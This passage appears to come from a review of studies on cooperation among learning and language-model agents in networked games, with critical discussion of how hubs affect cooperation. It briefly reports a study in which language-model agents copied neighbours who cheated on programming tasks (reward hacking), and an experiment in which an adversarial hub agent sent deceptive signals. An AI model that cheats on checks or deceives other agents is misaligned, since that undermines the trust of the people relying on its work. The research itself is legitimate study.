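*Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of a central learner. Its learner, COOPER, learns how to rate other agents and how to act on those ratings. Ten agents played a donation game in random pairs, with a benefit of 0.5 and a cost of 0.3. The network carried only gossip, so a hub could exchange ratings with more agents but did not play more games.

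Song and colleagues put one COOPER learner at the hub of a scale-free network, with nine scripted agents around it. The scripted agents defected against anyone whose reputation was 0.5 or lower, on a scale from −1 to 1. All reputations started at zero, so the scripted agents would never have cooperated on their own. Each time an agent cooperated with a scripted agent, the scripted agent raised that partner's rating by 0.25. Without gossip, the learner would have had to cooperate with the same agent three times before that agent cooperated in return.

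The learner cooperated, and gossip spread its good reputation. The scripted agents then began to cooperate with it, which improved their own reputations and led them to cooperate with one another. The group earned more with COOPER than with other kinds of learner. Here one agent's cooperation did cause others to cooperate, although the others were scripted to respond to a sufficiently good reputation.

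The learner may not have needed to be at the hub. Song and colleagues compared COOPER with other learning methods but did not report a run with the same learner at the edge of the network. In a scale-free network of ten agents, the average path is only 1.5 to 1.7 links, so gossip about an agent at the edge would also reach everyone quickly.

Song and colleagues also ran populations made up entirely of COOPER learners. Cooperation was highest on scale-free networks and lowest when every agent was linked to every other. To explain this, they cite earlier work in which hubs support cooperation, but in their own analysis of the scale-free network, the agents with few links were generally more cooperative than the hub. These agents cooperated after every outcome except mutual cooperation, after which they cooperated only some of the time. The hub tended to defect against partners it had previously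 cooperated with.

Cooperation was 72.6% with ten agents on a scale-free network, but 39.8% with 30 and 33.6% with 60 after the same amount of training. Song and colleagues suggest that gossip takes longer to spread in larger populations. When ten agents could lie about reputations, cooperation fell to 47%. It was 38% when all agents started with a perfect reputation instead of a neutral one.

### Language models in place of people

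Language models can play on the same networks as people, which allows a direct comparison. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Spanish pupils with a language model in place of each pupil. They tested nine models on the lattice and chose Llama 4 for the main runs because its overall cooperation was closest to the pupils'. The prompts called the two moves green and brown so that the model would be less likely to recognise the Prisoner's Dilemma.

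| Network | Average cooperation, people | Average cooperation, Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 36.8% | 29.1% |
| Network with hubs | 40.5% | 31.4% |

The network with hubs made little difference to either group. But the model followed a different rule from people. Its response to neighbours' cooperation was often steeper, and on the lattice its agents differed from one another much less than the pupils did. Other language models produced very different levels of cooperation on the same lattice, so a finding about hubs with one model may not hold for another.

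Some language models copy their neighbours' behaviour. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied networks of 256 agents solving programming problems and found that 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Every agent saw the work of six neighbours, so the experiment provides evidence about copying but not about centrality.

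In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026), eight language-model agents played 16 rounds and could also reconsider some of their links after each round. Cooperating meant paying $0.05 per neighbour to give each neighbour $0.10. Populations of the more cooperative models, Mistral and Llama 3, tended to gain links, while populations of the less cooperative Gemma 3 lost them.

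When Fardnia and colleagues mixed four models, overall cooperation was 76% when the starting network was random, 70% when it was Barabási–Albert and 66% when it was a small world. These figures do not isolate the effect of hubs, because the starting networks also had very different numbers of links, averaging 2.5, 3.5 and 6.25 per agent respectively. Each group had only eight agents, so an agent could have at most seven links, and a hub could have only a few more than the average agent. The instructions had a larger effect than the network, with cooperation at 65% under neutral instructions and 93% when the prompt asked agents to maximise the wealth of society.

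### Hubs with assigned personalities

*NetworkGames* gives the clearest evidence that changing language-model hubs changes cooperation. It placed 50 agents on a fixed Barabási–Albert network with 96 links and used Axelrod's payoffs. Each agent received one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types and chose a separate move for each neighbour. Before choosing, the agent saw the history of its games with that neighbour, the neighbour's personality type and the share of its own neighbours that had just cooperated.

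In two-player games, agents with "feeling" personalities cooperated 76% of the time and those with "thinking" personalities 22%. In the hub experiment, the five best-connected agents all received either a prosocial feeling type or a "rational" thinking type. The other 45 agents had random types, as did all 50 in the baseline. The table shows average cooperation, including repeat runs and larger networks in which the best-connected 10% of agents were again the hubs.

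| Network | Random types everywhere | Prosocial hubs | Rational hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 agents, first run | 43.8% | 67.5% | 28.0% |
| 50 agents, second run | 56.5% | 70.4% | 36.8% |
| 50 agents, third run | 49.2% | 54.8% | 27.5% |
| 100 agents | 46.0% | 66.9% | 31.0% |
| 300 agents | 46.2% | 61.5% | 38.8% |

The paper's main claim is that changing the hubs doubles cooperation, from 28% with rational hubs to 67% with prosocial hubs in the first run. Relative to that run's baseline, prosocial hubs raised cooperation by 24 percentage points and rational hubs lowered it by 16. Averaged over the three runs with 50 agents, the increase was 14 points and the decrease was 19.

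The effect had the same direction in every run, but the size of the gain is uncertain. In the third run it was only 6 points, less than the baseline's 13-point range across runs. With 300 agents, prosocial hubs still added 15 points, while the damage from rational hubs shrank to 7 points. *NetworkGames* suggests that agents beyond the hubs' direct reach can form cooperative groups.

The experiment has no control with five prosocial agents in random positions, and the simulations with committed cooperators lack the same comparison. By a rough calculation, raising five agents' cooperation from the average of 49% to 76% would by itself raise the average across all 50 by less than 3 points. The prosocial agents' position, or at least their number of links, therefore probably accounts for most of the 24-point gain in the first run.

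This does not mean that cooperation spread through the network. *NetworkGames* appears to measure cooperation as the share of all links, including the hubs' own, on which both agents cooperate. The five hubs are probably on nearly half of those links. If exactly half the links involved a hub and cooperation on the rest stayed at 43.8%, mutual cooperation on the hubs' links would have to reach 91% to produce the overall 67.5%. That would require nearly all the hubs' neighbours to cooperate with them, but not to treat anyone else differently. Reporting cooperation separately for links without a hub would show whether the effect spread further.

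The neighbours may also have responded to the hubs' labels before seeing how the hubs behaved. In a separate test, agents without a personality still treated partners according to stereotypes about their types. Hiding the hubs' types from their neighbours would show how much of the effect came from the hubs' behaviour.

In another test, cooperation fell from about 45% to 25% when agents no longer saw what share of their neighbours had cooperated. Removing the history of their games with each partner hardly changed cooperation, so the agents seemed to respond more to their neighbours' overall behaviour than to a particular partner's record. A hub's behaviour could therefore matter because it counts towards the share that many agents see. For an agent with two neighbours, a neighbouring hub accounts for half of that share.

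Hubs alone did not raise cooperation. When agents had random personalities, the scale-free network had less cooperation than a regular one in all three runs with 50 agents. These results come from Llama 3.2, a small, three-billion-parameter model. Tests with small versions of Gemma and Qwen produced much less cooperation, though with Gemma the scale-free network had slightly more than the regular one. These tests changed the network but not the hubs' personalities, so they do not show whether the hub effect holds for other models.

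*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) varied which agent was at the hub of a star network in a coordination game, where cooperating is worthwhile if the others cooperate too. One agent was an adversary that sent misleading signals. The honest agents cooperated only 13.3% of the time when the adversary was at the hub, and more often when an honest agent was there. A deceptive hub was particularly damaging because the outer agents could not check its message with anyone else. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, an honest hub would face a harder task, because its neighbours could gain by defecting even if they believed its promise to cooperate.
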